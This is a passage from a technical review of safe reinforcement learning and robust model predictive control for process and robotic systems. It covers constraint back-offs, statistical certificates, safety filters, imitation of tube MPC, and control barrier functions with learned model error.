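In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) apply back-offs to Q-learning, which learns a function $Q(x,u)$ that estimates the total future reward after taking action $u$ in state $x$. For each constraint, they also train a network $G_j(x,u)$ to estimate the largest value that $g_j$ will reach during the rest of the run. The estimate has to cover future steps because an action that is harmless now can make a later violation unavoidable.

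The policy chooses the action that solves

$$\max_u Q(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(x,u)+b_j\le 0\ \text{ for every } j.$$

This version has to solve an optimisation problem for every action. An evolutionary search took about 0.03 seconds per action on one of the test systems, compared with 0.4 seconds for nonlinear predictive control.

Pan and colleagues start training with negative back-offs, which loosen the constraints, and shrink them towards zero as training proceeds. After training, they use a root-finding method to tighten the constraints until the share of successful simulated runs matches the target. They use the raw share for this tuning and mention a lower confidence bound only as an alternative.

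The back-off also accounts for errors in the learned networks. An optimiser tends to choose actions for which $G_j$ is too low, just as it favours policies whose performance a model overestimates. The simulated runs record the actual constraint values, so these errors show up as violations and increase the back-off.

### Results on simulated reactors

Both groups test their methods on a simulated bioreactor in which a cyanobacterium produces phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The controller sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate to maximize the final product concentration. The nitrate concentration must stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass must stay below 0.011. Petsagkourakis and colleagues also train a policy on a Gaussian-process model fitted to data from eight batches. Pan and colleagues also test their method on a chemical reactor with limits on temperature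 and volume.

| Study and system | Target | Satisfied without back-offs | Satisfied with back-offs | Objective without | Objective with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis, known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Petsagkourakis, Gaussian-process model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |
| Pan, bioreactor | 99% | 18% | 99% | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| Pan, chemical reactor | 90% | 56% | 91% | 680 | 532 |

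Back-offs clearly work in these simulations, but they worsen the objective, by about 2% on the bioreactor with known equations and by 22% on the chemical reactor, where the target was also looser.

Small uncertainties were enough to cause frequent violations. For the bioreactor, Pan and colleagues set the variance of each uncertain parameter to 10% of its mean, so the standard deviations were only 1.5% to 2.4% of the means. If a policy operates right at a limit, even errors this small can cause a violation.

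The final test of 400 runs is too small to confirm that the targets were met. With four violations in 400 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. For the chemical reactor, the upper limit is about 12%, and the target is 10%.

Pan and colleagues also compare their method with nominal predictive control, which violated the constraints in 53% of runs on the bioreactor and 66% on the chemical reactor. Because this controller had no margin, the comparison shows the value of a margin but gives little evidence about whether a trained policy is better than a predictive controller with back-offs, such as the one Bradford and colleagues had already built.

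### Adding plant-model mismatch

These policies were trained on a simulator, and a real plant may behave differently. Mowbray and colleagues address this by using the variance of their Gaussian-process model both for the margin and as a separate penalty in the reward. The penalty discourages the policy from visiting states where the model is uncertain, which helps prevent it from exploiting the model's errors.

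Their margin for constraint $j$ is

$$\xi_j\sqrt{\frac{1-\iota}{\iota}}\;\sigma_{j,t},\qquad 0\le\xi_j\le1,$$

where $\sigma_{j,t}$ is the predicted standard deviation of the constrained quantity and $\iota$ is the permitted violation probability. The square root comes from Cantelli's inequality. Because the full margin is usually far too large, Bayesian optimisation tunes the factor $\xi_j$.

The test system is a simulated process in which microalgae produce lutein, another pigment. Each batch lasts six days, with one control decision per day and three constraints. The Gaussian process learns from 32 simulated batches with varied inputs, and the policy trains on functions drawn from it using the sampling method from the previous section. The researchers then run the policy on the original equations with random parameters. They call this the "real process", but it involves no physical plant,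 so the mismatch is between a learned model and a simulator.

| Controller | Model it uses | Runs that satisfied all constraints | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with back-offs | Gaussian process | 500 of 500 | 15.23 |
| Open-loop optimisation (four initial states) | True equations, nominal parameters | 4.8% to 6.8% | 16.61 to 16.68 |
| Nominal predictive control | True equations, nominal parameters | 14.8% | 11.58 |

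The policy achieved an objective about 8% worse than open-loop optimisation and satisfied the constraints in every run. Its objective on the Gaussian-process model was 15.29, close to its value on the plant. For the one constraint where the model and the plant visibly differed, the model's 99% range contained the plant's. This test was more demanding than those in the earlier studies because the policy had never trained on the plant.

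Predictive control achieved a low objective even though the controller knew the true equations and measured the state at every step. Mowbray and colleagues attribute this to random variation, which often pushed the process past a limit, after which the optimiser could find no admissible plan. The controller then solved a substitute problem that minimised the violation. Any nominal controller without a margin will have this difficulty near a constraint.

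Mowbray and colleagues think their method is "likely to be competitive" with stochastic predictive control, but they did not compare the two. They acknowledge that their benchmarks do not represent the state of the art. They also did not include a policy trained without the variance penalty, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the margin and how much from avoiding uncertain states.

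### What the tuned factor gives up

Mowbray and colleagues allow a joint violation probability of 0.001 and divide it equally among three constraints, so $\iota\approx0.00033$. Cantelli's inequality then requires a margin of about 55 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 1% of a limit, the margin would take up more than half the permitted range. For Gaussian errors, 3.4 standard deviations would be enough, which corresponds to $\xi=0.06$.

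If the factor is below 1, Cantelli's inequality no longer proves that the margin is large enough. Even a factor of 1 would not prove that the joint constraint holds, because the allowed probability of violation is divided among the three constraints but not the six time steps. A union bound over all 18 combinations would require a margin of about 134 standard deviations. The inequality therefore determines only how the margin varies, with larger margins where the model is more uncertain. The evidence for safety comes from the simulations used to tune the factor.

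The tuning objective is also surprisingly lenient. It multiplies the process objective by

$$\exp\!\big(-(p_{\text{low}}-0.999)^2\big),$$

apart from a small deduction for variability. If $p_{\text{low}}$ falls from 0.999 to 0.9, this factor drops by only 1%. A policy that violated the constraints in nearly one batch in ten could therefore have won by producing 1% more. The selected policy did much better than that, but the objective did not force it to.

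Petsagkourakis and colleagues use a stricter rule, which minimises the squared distance between $p_{\text{low}}$ and the target. Their tolerance for this squared distance is $10^{-4}$, so with a target of 0.99 the algorithm may stop when $p_{\text{low}}$ is 0.98, but their theorem covers only policies whose $p_{\text{low}}$ reaches the target.

### What 500 successful runs can show

At 95% confidence, 500 runs without a violation give a lower bound of 0.994 on the probability that a run has no violation. This is strong evidence that the policy fails in fewer than one batch in a hundred, but does not establish the stated target of 99.9%, which would require 2,995 runs without a violation. Mowbray and colleagues nevertheless report a lower bound of 1.0.

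A misprint may seem to explain this. In general, the Clopper–Pearson bound is

$$p_{\text{low}}=1-\text{betainv}(1-\varepsilon,\;S+1-k,\;k),$$

where betainv gives a quantile of the beta distribution. An earlier bisection-based version of the training algorithm, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020), prints this formula correctly. Both later papers, by Petsagkourakis and colleagues and by Mowbray and colleagues, print $\varepsilon$ in place of $1-\varepsilon$. For 500 successful runs and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the misprinted formula gives 0.9999.

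However, the reported numbers suggest that the code used the correct formula. For one open-loop benchmark, Mowbray and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.036 and an observed share of 0.056. The misprinted formula would have given a value above 0.056. The 1.0 is therefore more likely to be about 0.99, rounded to one decimal place. The 97% in the second study by Petsagkourakis and colleagues also fits the correct formula. For 970 successes in 1,000 runs, that formula gives a lower bound of about 0.955 at 99% confidence, close to the target of 0.95.

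### Fresh samples

The algorithm evaluates many policies and keeps one based on its simulation results. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for this selection. Suppose 13 candidate policies all fall just short of the target, and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is about 12%, so the nominal 99% confidence falls to about 88%.

This weakness has two easy remedies, since simulated runs take little computation. One is to divide $\varepsilon$ by the number of candidates, which raises the number of successful runs required for a 99% target from 459 to 714. The other is to test the selected policy on a new set of runs. The published algorithms of Petsagkourakis and colleagues and of Mowbray and colleagues contain no such step, although Mowbray and colleagues' 500 plant runs serve the same purpose because the tuning never used them.

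### From simulator to plant

Running more simulations doesn't reduce the mismatch between the simulator and the plant, and the certificate doesn't measure it. Suppose the two distributions of the next state differ by at most $\delta$ in every situation, on the scale from 0 to 1 introduced earlier. The probability of satisfying the constraints over $T$ steps can then differ by up to $T\delta$. For a six-step batch and a target of 99.9%, $\delta$ would have to be well below 0.0002 for the certificate to carry over to the plant. This is a worst case, and the lutein policy evidently tolerated larger errors.

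Drawing functions from a Gaussian process includes some model error in the simulation, but it changes what the success rate means. A 99% success rate over sampled functions could mean that every possible plant fails in 1% of its batches, or that 1% of the possible plants fail in every batch. The second case is much worse for an engineer with one plant, because the failures would continue until someone changed the policy. The rate also depends on the disputed assumption that the real plant is a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process.

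Mowbray and colleagues warn that performance is likely to deteriorate if a batch starts from a state poorly represented in the training distribution of initial states. A trained policy returns an action in any state without warning, whereas a predictive controller would at least report when it found no admissible plan.

### Learning the margin from real runs

An engineer could avoid the simulator by counting successes on the plant itself, but for the six-day lutein process, 299 successful batches would take almost five years, and 2,995 would take 49 years.

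Constraints that apply to each time step separately provide data much faster. *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, 2025) uses such data to learn the margin of a predictive controller while it operates. The method records whether the system satisfied the constraint under a given margin and fits a Gaussian-process model to these yes-or-no outcomes. It then uses the model to estimate the smallest margin that achieves the required probability. The paper shows that, with suitable settings, the resulting margins meet the chance constraint up to an arbitrarily small error with high probability, even if the noise distribution is unknown.

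Learning margins from closed-loop outcomes accounts for everything that affects the real system, including model error and the controller's imperfections. However, the learner has to observe violations to find out which margins are too small. At the right margin, 1,000 steps contain about 50 violations if the permitted rate is 5% per step, but only about one if it is 0.1%. With so few violations, the learner can hardly distinguish a margin that is just large enough from one that is far too large. The method therefore suits limits that the system may occasionally exceed, such as a comfort range in a building, much better than limits where a single violation causes damage.

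## Predictive controllers as policy, filter and teacher

Back-off methods rely on a count of simulated runs instead of the proof used in tube predictive control. Three other approaches keep the tightened planning problem and combine it with learning. In the first, the predictive controller is the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters. In the second, the controller checks the actions of a separate policy, which can be trained by any method. In the third, the controller serves as the teacher for a neural network that later replaces it.

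### The controller as policy

A robust predictive controller contains many numbers that an engineer would normally choose: the weights in the objective, the model matrices $A$ and $B$, the feedback gain $K$ and the disturbance set $W$. Zanon and Gros collect them in a vector $\theta$ and tune them with Q-learning. The planner itself supplies the functions that Q-learning needs. The optimal objective value with the first action fixed at $u$ is $Q_\theta(x,u)$, the predicted total cost of taking $u$ in state $x$. With the first action left free, it is $V_\theta(x)$. After each step, the algorithm moves $\theta$ part of the way towards the solution of

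$$\min_\theta\big(\ell+\gamma V(x')-Q_\theta(x,u)\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Hw\le h\ \text{ for every observed error } w.$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of the step, $x'$ is the next state, and $V(x')$ uses the current parameters. The objective fits the predicted cost to what actually happened. The parameters $\theta$ include $H$ and $h$, which describe the flat faces of the disturbance set $W=\{w:Hw\le h\}$. The constraint therefore forces $W$ to contain every error seen so far.

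Without this constraint, the learner could make $W$ too small to cover the real errors, since smaller margins let the system run closer to its limits, where performance is often best. Suppose the errors in the scalar example have so far reached 0.08, and the learner would otherwise lower the bound to 0.05. The constraint holds the bound at 0.08, so the long-run margin is 0.16 instead of 0.10.

The algorithm doesn't need to store errors that lie inside the convex hull of the others, since they add no restriction, and a small linear program can test for this. But if the learner changes $A$ or $B$, it must recompute all past errors from the recorded states and actions. Zanon and Gros therefore keep the model fixed in their experiments. The model is linear, so any nonlinearity in the real system counts as disturbance and widens the margins.

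The convex hull is the smallest valid choice of $W$, but it usually has too many faces for fast computation. The learner therefore fits a simpler set and adjusts where that set fits tightly. In the first experiment, the state is a position and a velocity, each limited to $\pm1$. The true disturbances fill an octagon, but the learned set has only four sides. When the target position moved to the upper limit, the learner reshaped the set to fit closely around the disturbances that push the system towards that limit. This reduced the long-run margin on position by about 0.019.

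The second experiment simulates an industrial evaporator for 10,000 steps. The learner adjusts the objective, the gain and the disturbance set, which moves the terminal set towards the cheapest operating point. Zanon and Gros show how the sets change but give no closed-loop costs, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

### Errors not yet seen

Zanon and Gros prove that the probability of any violation is at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability, given the data, that the estimated set contains every possible error. They say $\eta$ is generally difficult to compute, so the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound.

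If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, the next error has roughly a 14% chance of falling outside the convex hull in the first experiment. After a run of 200 steps, that hull had 28 faces and therefore 28 corners. A new error lies outside the old hull exactly when it is a corner of the new one, and each of the 201 errors is equally likely to be a corner, so the probability is about $28/201$. For a looser, four-sided set whose sides have fixed directions and each touch the outermost error, the probability is at most $4/201$, or about 2%. Sides that can turn, as in the experiment, can fit more tightly, so new errors can fall outside more often.

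A crude set around an octagon leaves some unused room in every direction, which protects against errors slightly larger than those observed. In the experiment, the learner also removed this room in the direction of the active limit, exactly where it was useful. If the errors depend on the state, they do not come from a single distribution, and a policy that moves into new regions can encounter much larger ones.

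### Updating the bound without losing feasibility

A parameter update can break recursive feasibility even if it makes $W$ smaller overall, because the set may still grow in one direction. A new gain can also increase some margins.

Zanon and Gros suggest three remedies: accepting an update only if the planning problem still has a solution, reducing the step until it does, or adding feasibility as a constraint on the update. All three work because, if the problem has a solution at the current state under the new parameters, the usual proof applies from then on. Zanon and Gros did not encounter infeasibility in their simulations.

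These remedies work for updates that the learner can decline. But an error outside $W$ forces an update, because it shows that the old bound was wrong. The algorithm then moves each face of $W$ outwards just far enough to include the new error. If this leaves no admissible plan, the controller has to allow constraint violations, with a penalty, until the system is back within the limits.

### Learned limits on the controller's parameters

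The requirement for a fixed linear model is a serious restriction for strongly nonlinear systems. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, avoid it by learning directly which controller parameters are safe. They run a complete episode with parameters $\theta$ and record the largest value $z_j(\theta)$ that each constraint function reached, where a positive value means a violation. A Gaussian process fitted to these records predicts $z_j$ for parameters not yet tried, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The next update must satisfy

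$$\mu_j(\theta)+\Phi^{-1}(\beta)\,\sigma_j(\theta)\le0,$$

where $\beta$ is the required probability of safety and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the quantile function of the normal distribution.

This method tightens constraints in parameter space. Like any pointwise bound, its bound is less reliable when the learner searches for parameters that pass the test, as it does here. Airaldi and colleagues also assume that $\theta$ alone determines whether an episode is safe, which requires each episode to repeat the same task from the same starting point.

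If no update passes, the algorithm multiplies $\beta$ by a factor below 1 until one does. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge that this trades safety for feasibility. Starting at 0.9 with a factor of 0.9, $\beta$ falls to 0.48 after six reductions. Below 0.5 the quantile is negative, so the margin loosens the constraint and admits parameters whose mean prediction under the Gaussian process is unsafe. The printed algorithm has no step that raises $\beta$ again. The problem is most likely to matter in the first episodes, when data are scarce. Airaldi and colleagues suggest starting from prior data or from parameters known to be safe.

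### The controller as filter

To explore safely, Zanon and Gros add a term to the planner's objective that pulls the first action towards a random one, while all the tightened constraints remain in force. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, make a similar problem the basis of a safety filter. Their planner has no performance objective at all. It receives an action $u_L$ from any policy, or even from a human driver, and looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close to $u_L$ as possible:

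$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}}\|v_0-u_L\|$$

subject to the following conditions:

1. The plan starts at the measured state and follows the nominal model.
2. At step $i$, every state and input limit is tightened by a fraction $\epsilon_i$.
3. At step $i$, the model's error bound at the planned state and action is at most $(1-\epsilon_i)\,\hat e$, where $\hat e$ is the tolerated error.
4. The plan ends in a terminal set, also tightened, from which a known controller keeps the system within its limits.

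If a plan can begin with $u_L$, the filter applies $u_L$ unchanged. Otherwise it applies the first action of the closest safe plan.

The margins follow the recursion of Köhler and colleagues, with a contraction rate $\rho<1$ under feedback:

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{i-1}).$$

The third condition keeps plans out of regions where the model is too inaccurate for these margins. It does so without computing those regions in advance, a difficult computation that would have to be repeated after every model update.

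The engineer has to choose $\epsilon$ and $\hat e$ together. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every $\epsilon>0$ there is some $\hat e>0$ that makes the filter safe at all times with the stated probability, provided a plan exists at the start. In the proof, $\hat e$ is the smallest of five upper limits. Four are proportional to $\epsilon$ and ensure that the state, input, terminal and model-error conditions can absorb one error. The fifth keeps the error small enough for the feedback to work. The stated probability is the probability that the error bound holds, and this bound has to be uniform.

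### The backup plan

The terminal set need not satisfy the strict conditions for recursive feasibility, so the filter may find a full plan at one step and none at the next. It then solves the same problem with a shorter horizon. Suppose the last full plan had 20 steps. One step later, the remaining 19 steps, corrected by the feedback, still form an admissible plan because, as in the tube proof, the margins shrink by at least as much as one error can shift the plan. At each later step, if the filter still finds no 20-step plan, it looks for one with 18 steps, then 17, and so on. After at most 20 steps, the system is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

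SafeMPC has a similar fallback, but it follows the rest of its old plan. The filter replans at each step, so it can still choose the safe action closest to the policy's proposal.

The proof assumes that the nominal model does not change while a backup plan is in use. After a model update, the rest of the old plan may violate the new conditions. Wabersich and Zeilinger update the model only between episodes. For a system that runs continuously, a cautious rule would be to adopt a new model only once it yields a full plan from the current state. Until then, the old backup plan remains valid as long as the old error bound still holds.

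### When the tolerated error is too small

The backup plan doesn't help if the filter finds no plan at the first step. This happens if $\hat e$ is smaller than the model's error bound along every route to the terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest changing the tightening or improving the model.

A larger $\epsilon$ permits a larger $\hat e$ only up to a point. In the scalar example with $\rho=0.5$, $\hat e$ can equal $\epsilon$ if the error bound changes slowly enough with the state. Late in a long plan, the margin on the state approaches $2\epsilon$ and, by the third condition, the tolerated error falls towards $(1-2\epsilon)\,\epsilon$.

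| $\epsilon$ | Largest nominal state late in the plan | Tolerated error at the first step | Tolerated error late in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The late tolerance never exceeds 0.125. If the model's error bound exceeds this value everywhere, no choice of $\epsilon$ makes a long plan feasible. The engineer then needs more data, or a terminal set close enough to reach with a short plan.

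### The pendulum experiment

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without leaving the range from −60° to 185°. The learning policy had a single parameter, the time at which the motor switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, the pendulum reached upright without violating the limits. Without the filter, the policy violated them. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

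The plans had 20 steps, with $\epsilon=0.02$. The published contraction rate of 0.99 applies to the squared distance, so the distance shrinks by only 0.5% per step. The margin therefore grows to 38% of each limit by the end of the plan, compared with 40% without any feedback. It lowers the upper limit from 185° to about 177.6° just two steps ahead, so every full backup plan for the upright pendulum must start swinging it back down almost immediately.

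The experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not test the guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins using simulated runs, much as back-offs are chosen. Their error bound was one standard deviation of the model's prediction, which a Gaussian error exceeds about a third of the time. The model also consists of polynomials up to the fifth degree, while the true equations contain a sine, so no parameter values make the two agree exactly. The standard deviation does not account for this difference.

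### The controller as teacher

Both approaches so far solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may take too long. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, train a neural network to imitate a robust predictive controller, so that only the network has to run online. The network's action differs from the controller's by some error $d$:

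$$u=\pi_{\text{MPC}}(x)+d.$$

The controller's proof is the same whether $d$ comes from a faulty actuator or an imperfect imitation. Hertneck and colleagues therefore tighten the constraints so that the controller tolerates any input error of size up to $\eta$ (here an error bound, not the probability above). The proof of constraint satisfaction then also covers the network, provided its output always stays within $\eta$ of the controller's.

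A trained network comes with no such bound, so they check it by sampling. They start the system at random states and let the network control it until it reaches the terminal set. A run passes if the network stayed within $\eta$ of the controller at every state it visited. If a share $\hat p$ of $S$ runs passes, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true share with confidence $1-\delta$:

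$$p\ge\hat p-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}}.$$

The example is a simulated chemical reactor. The coolant flow ranges from 0 to 2, and the tolerated error is $\eta=0.0051$, about 0.26% of that range. The published constants imply that even this small tolerance tightens each state limit by about 27% at the end of the 180-step horizon. Still, the contraction-based margins make the method possible. According to Hertneck and colleagues, an older design based on Lipschitz constants would have tolerated an error of at most $10^{-41}$.

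The network was trained on 1.6 million samples and checked on 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% passed. Subtracting the margin of 0.87 percentage points given by Hoeffding's inequality leaves a true pass rate of at least 99% with 99% confidence, which meets the target. The procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The trained network needed 3 milliseconds per action. The predictive controller needed 0.71 seconds, which would have been too slow in this implementation because the reactor model has a time step of 0.1 seconds.

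Hoeffding's inequality requires far more runs than necessary here. To confirm a pass rate of at least 99% at 99% confidence, it requires about 26,500 runs even if all pass, while the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 459. Applied to the same 34,980 runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound would give about 99.8%. The looseness of Hoeffding's inequality may explain why a later imitation controller, mentioned in the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), struggled to pass the Hoeffding check at high probability levels although it worked well in practice.

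The 99% refers to randomly chosen starting states. The reactor model has no random disturbance, so each starting state either always passes the check or always fails it. If the failing states lie close together and a plant often starts there, the check could fail much more often than 1% of the time. However, a failed check does not necessarily mean a violated constraint, because the constraints are tightened for the worst case.

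The margin in this example covers only the imitation error, which is enough only if the model is exact. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) divides the tolerated disturbance between imitation error and model error. If the controller tolerates 0.1 in total and the model error can reach 0.07, the network may contribute at most 0.03, though a more accurate model would allow a less accurate network.

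More recent work tries to make the sampling check unnecessary. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training procedure to achieve a chosen error bound. Under the paper's assumptions, the system then stays in the controller's feasible set from every state in the domain, which is a stronger guarantee than one about 99% of starting states.

### Using the tube as training data

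A tube also shows which states a disturbed system may visit, and this information is useful for training. A network trained on undisturbed flights, for example, has never seen the states into which a gust pushes a drone. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, take additional states from the tube around each demonstrated state. The correct action there requires no new optimisation, because the tube controller's feedback rule gives it directly:

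$$u^+=v+K(x^+-z).$$

They enclose the tube in a box and use the centre of each face. With eight state variables the box has 16 faces, so a 70-step demonstration yields 1,120 extra examples.

The test task was to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight for seven seconds, with wind forces of 25% to 30% of its weight that did not occur in the demonstrations. A run succeeded if the drone violated no state constraint. Behaviour cloning trains only on the expert's own flights, while DAgger also trains on the actions the expert would take in states that the network reaches.

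| Training method | Demonstrations until all test runs first succeeded | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never | Below 1% |
| DAgger | 7 | 98% |
| Behaviour cloning with random disturbances in training | 14 | 95% |
| DAgger with random disturbances in training | 10 | 100% |
| Either method with added tube states | 1 | 100% |

The network took 0.25 milliseconds per action on a laptop, compared with 55.3 milliseconds for the predictive controller. Networks trained on a single simulated demonstration also flew a real drone at up to 3 m/s in wind from three leaf blowers. *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* (Tagliabue and How, 2022) extends the method to policies that use camera images, again with one demonstration but only in simulation.

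These results are good evidence that tube states are efficient training data. The tube's guarantee does not extend to the network, because Tagliabue and colleagues do not bound the difference between the network and the controller. They also estimated the tube itself from random simulations.

### What runs online and what the margin covers

| Role of the controller | Computation at each step | Error the margin covers |
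|---|---|---|
| Policy | One planning problem, and new margins after each parameter update | Differences between the model and the system, as observed so far |
| Filter | The policy, then one planning problem | Model error up to the tolerated size |
| Teacher | One evaluation of a network | Imitation error, and model error if the design reserves a share for it |

The filter's margin doesn't have to cover mistakes by the policy, however large, because each plan starts with the exact action that the system will receive. An engineer can therefore replace the policy without repeating the safety analysis, which makes the filter the most flexible of the three. An imitating network has no such check while it runs, so the margin has to cover its mistakes in advance.

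The order is reversed for speed, and the fastest option is the hardest to update. In Zanon and Gros's implementation, recomputing the margins took about twice as long as solving the planning problem, which is still quick enough to do during operation. A filter can use a new model as soon as it finds a full plan with that model. But if new data show that the reactor's model error is larger than assumed, the engineer has to redesign the robust controller, sample it again, train a new network and repeat the check.

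## Barrier-function conditions with a margin for learned model error

The safety filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger allows an action only after finding a complete backup plan that starts with it. A control barrier function replaces the plan with one inequality about the current step. Errors then can't build up over a horizon, and the filter solves a much smaller optimisation problem, but an engineer has to supply a function for which checking one step is enough.

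### Limiting the approach to the boundary

A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the limit $x\le1$ in the scalar example, $h=1-x$ is simply the distance to the limit. In discrete time, the controller must choose actions for which

$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

The decay rate $\alpha$ is the largest fraction of $h$ that the system may lose in one step. With $\alpha=0.5$, a system at a distance of 0.4 may move to 0.2 and then to 0.1, but never crosses the limit. In continuous time, the condition is $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. For $h$ to be a control barrier function, every safe state must have at least one action that meets the condition.

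Most work on barrier functions uses continuous time and systems of the form

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u+e(x,u),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the engineer's model and $e$ is the model error. By the chain rule, $\dot h=\nabla h(x)^\top(f+gu+e)$. Without the error, the condition is linear in the action $u$, whatever the shape of $h$. The filter looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition. This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve at every time step.

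### Subtracting the effect of the error

Let $b$ be the most by which disturbance and model error can push $h$ below its predicted value in one step, and let $\hat x_{t+1}$ be the predicted state. The robust condition is

$$h(\hat x_{t+1})-b\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t).$$

In the scalar example, the prediction is $x+u$ and $b=0.1$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the condition becomes $1-x-u-0.1\ge0.5(1-x)$, or

$$u\le0.5(1-x)-0.1.$$

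The nominal system can rest only where $u=0$ is allowed, so $x=0.8$ is the closest it can come to the limit. The tube gave the same value.

The two agree because the right-hand side equals $-0.5(x-0.8)$, which is the tube's feedback correction around a nominal state of 0.8. If a policy keeps pushing the state towards the limit, the filter applies this action. The distance from 0.8 then follows the tube's error equation and never exceeds 0.2. They agree only if the decay rate matches the feedback gain, since the barrier margin is $b/\alpha$ and the tube margin in this example is $b/|K|$. With $\alpha=0.25$, the system would have to rest at 0.6 or below.

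Subtracting $b$ tightens the constraint in the usual sense, because rearranging the robust condition gives the ordinary condition for $h-b/\alpha$, which has a smaller safe set.

If the bound is too small, the violation is limited as long as the actuator can still deliver the required action. For example, if the real disturbance reaches 0.15, the state can move 0.3 from 0.8 and reach 1.1. In general, if the error exceeds the bound by $\varepsilon$ per step, $h$ falls no lower than $-\varepsilon/\alpha$.

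### Learning the error's effect on h

The filter doesn't need to know the whole model error, only its effect on $h$:

$$\Delta(x,u)=\nabla h(x)^\top e(x,u).$$

This is a single number, however many state variables the system has. In *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) learn it for a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with a limit on its tilt. They run the current controller, compute $\dot h$ from the recorded states, fit a correction to the model's prediction of $\dot h$, and build a new filter from the corrected model. Because each new filter may lead the Segway into unfamiliar states, they blend it with the original controller, using hand-chosen weights. In simulation, the vehicle's mass and electrical parameters differed from the model's by up to 15%. They report that the Segway eventually behaved safely,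 both in simulation and on the physical vehicle.

This filter has no margin, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining error in the correction reduces safety. *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020) bounds the resulting safety violation instead of adding a margin to prevent it. If the remaining error lowers $\dot h$ by at most $\delta$, then $h$ stays above $-\delta/\alpha$. Learning strengthens this guarantee by reducing $\delta$. On a physical Segway, $h$ stayed above the lower bounds calculated with and without learning.

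A Gaussian process supplies both the correction and a margin. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for $\Delta$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\mu(x,u)-\beta\,\sigma(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x).$$

The filter makes the system approach the boundary more slowly where the model is uncertain. If $\beta$ gives a valid uniform bound on the model error, the true condition holds whenever the tightened condition does.

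### A filter around a reinforcement-learning policy

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) puts a filter of this kind around two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. The filter uses the discrete-time condition with a linear $h$, so the problem remains a quadratic program. If no action meets the condition, the filter returns the one that violates it least.

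A filter can also slow learning. If a policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an ordinary update adjusts the policy around an action the car never took. Cheng and colleagues instead add the filter's earlier corrections to the policy, so that learning continues from the actions taken. A second neural network approximates the sum of these corrections. Its errors don't affect safety because the filter still checks the final action.

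In the first test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The model overestimated both the pendulum's mass and its length by 40%. With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe range during training, whereas both algorithms severely violated the limit without it. The first filtered policy stayed at the edge of the safe range, but by the end of training the filter no longer had to intervene.

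The second test simulated five cars in a line, with the policy driving the fourth. The filter enforced a gap of 2 metres and prevented all violations, even with DDPG, which never learned to drive well. Almost every run without the filter had collisions.

These experiments show the value of the filter more clearly than the value of the margin, since no run used the filter without a margin. They also depart from the theory. Cheng and colleagues equate two standard deviations with 95% confidence, although this is not a uniform bound. Their Gaussian process models the error as a function of the state alone. But in the pendulum test, the wrong mass and length make the true effect of a torque 2.7 times what the model predicts, so the error grows with the action.

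### When the error depends on the action

Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, include errors in how the action enters the dynamics. They choose a kernel that makes $\mu$ linear in the action and $\sigma^2$ quadratic. The standard deviation is then the length of a vector that depends linearly on the action, and the condition takes the form

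$$\beta\left\|G(x)\begin{bmatrix}1\\u\end{bmatrix}\right\|\le p(x)+q(x)^\top u.$$

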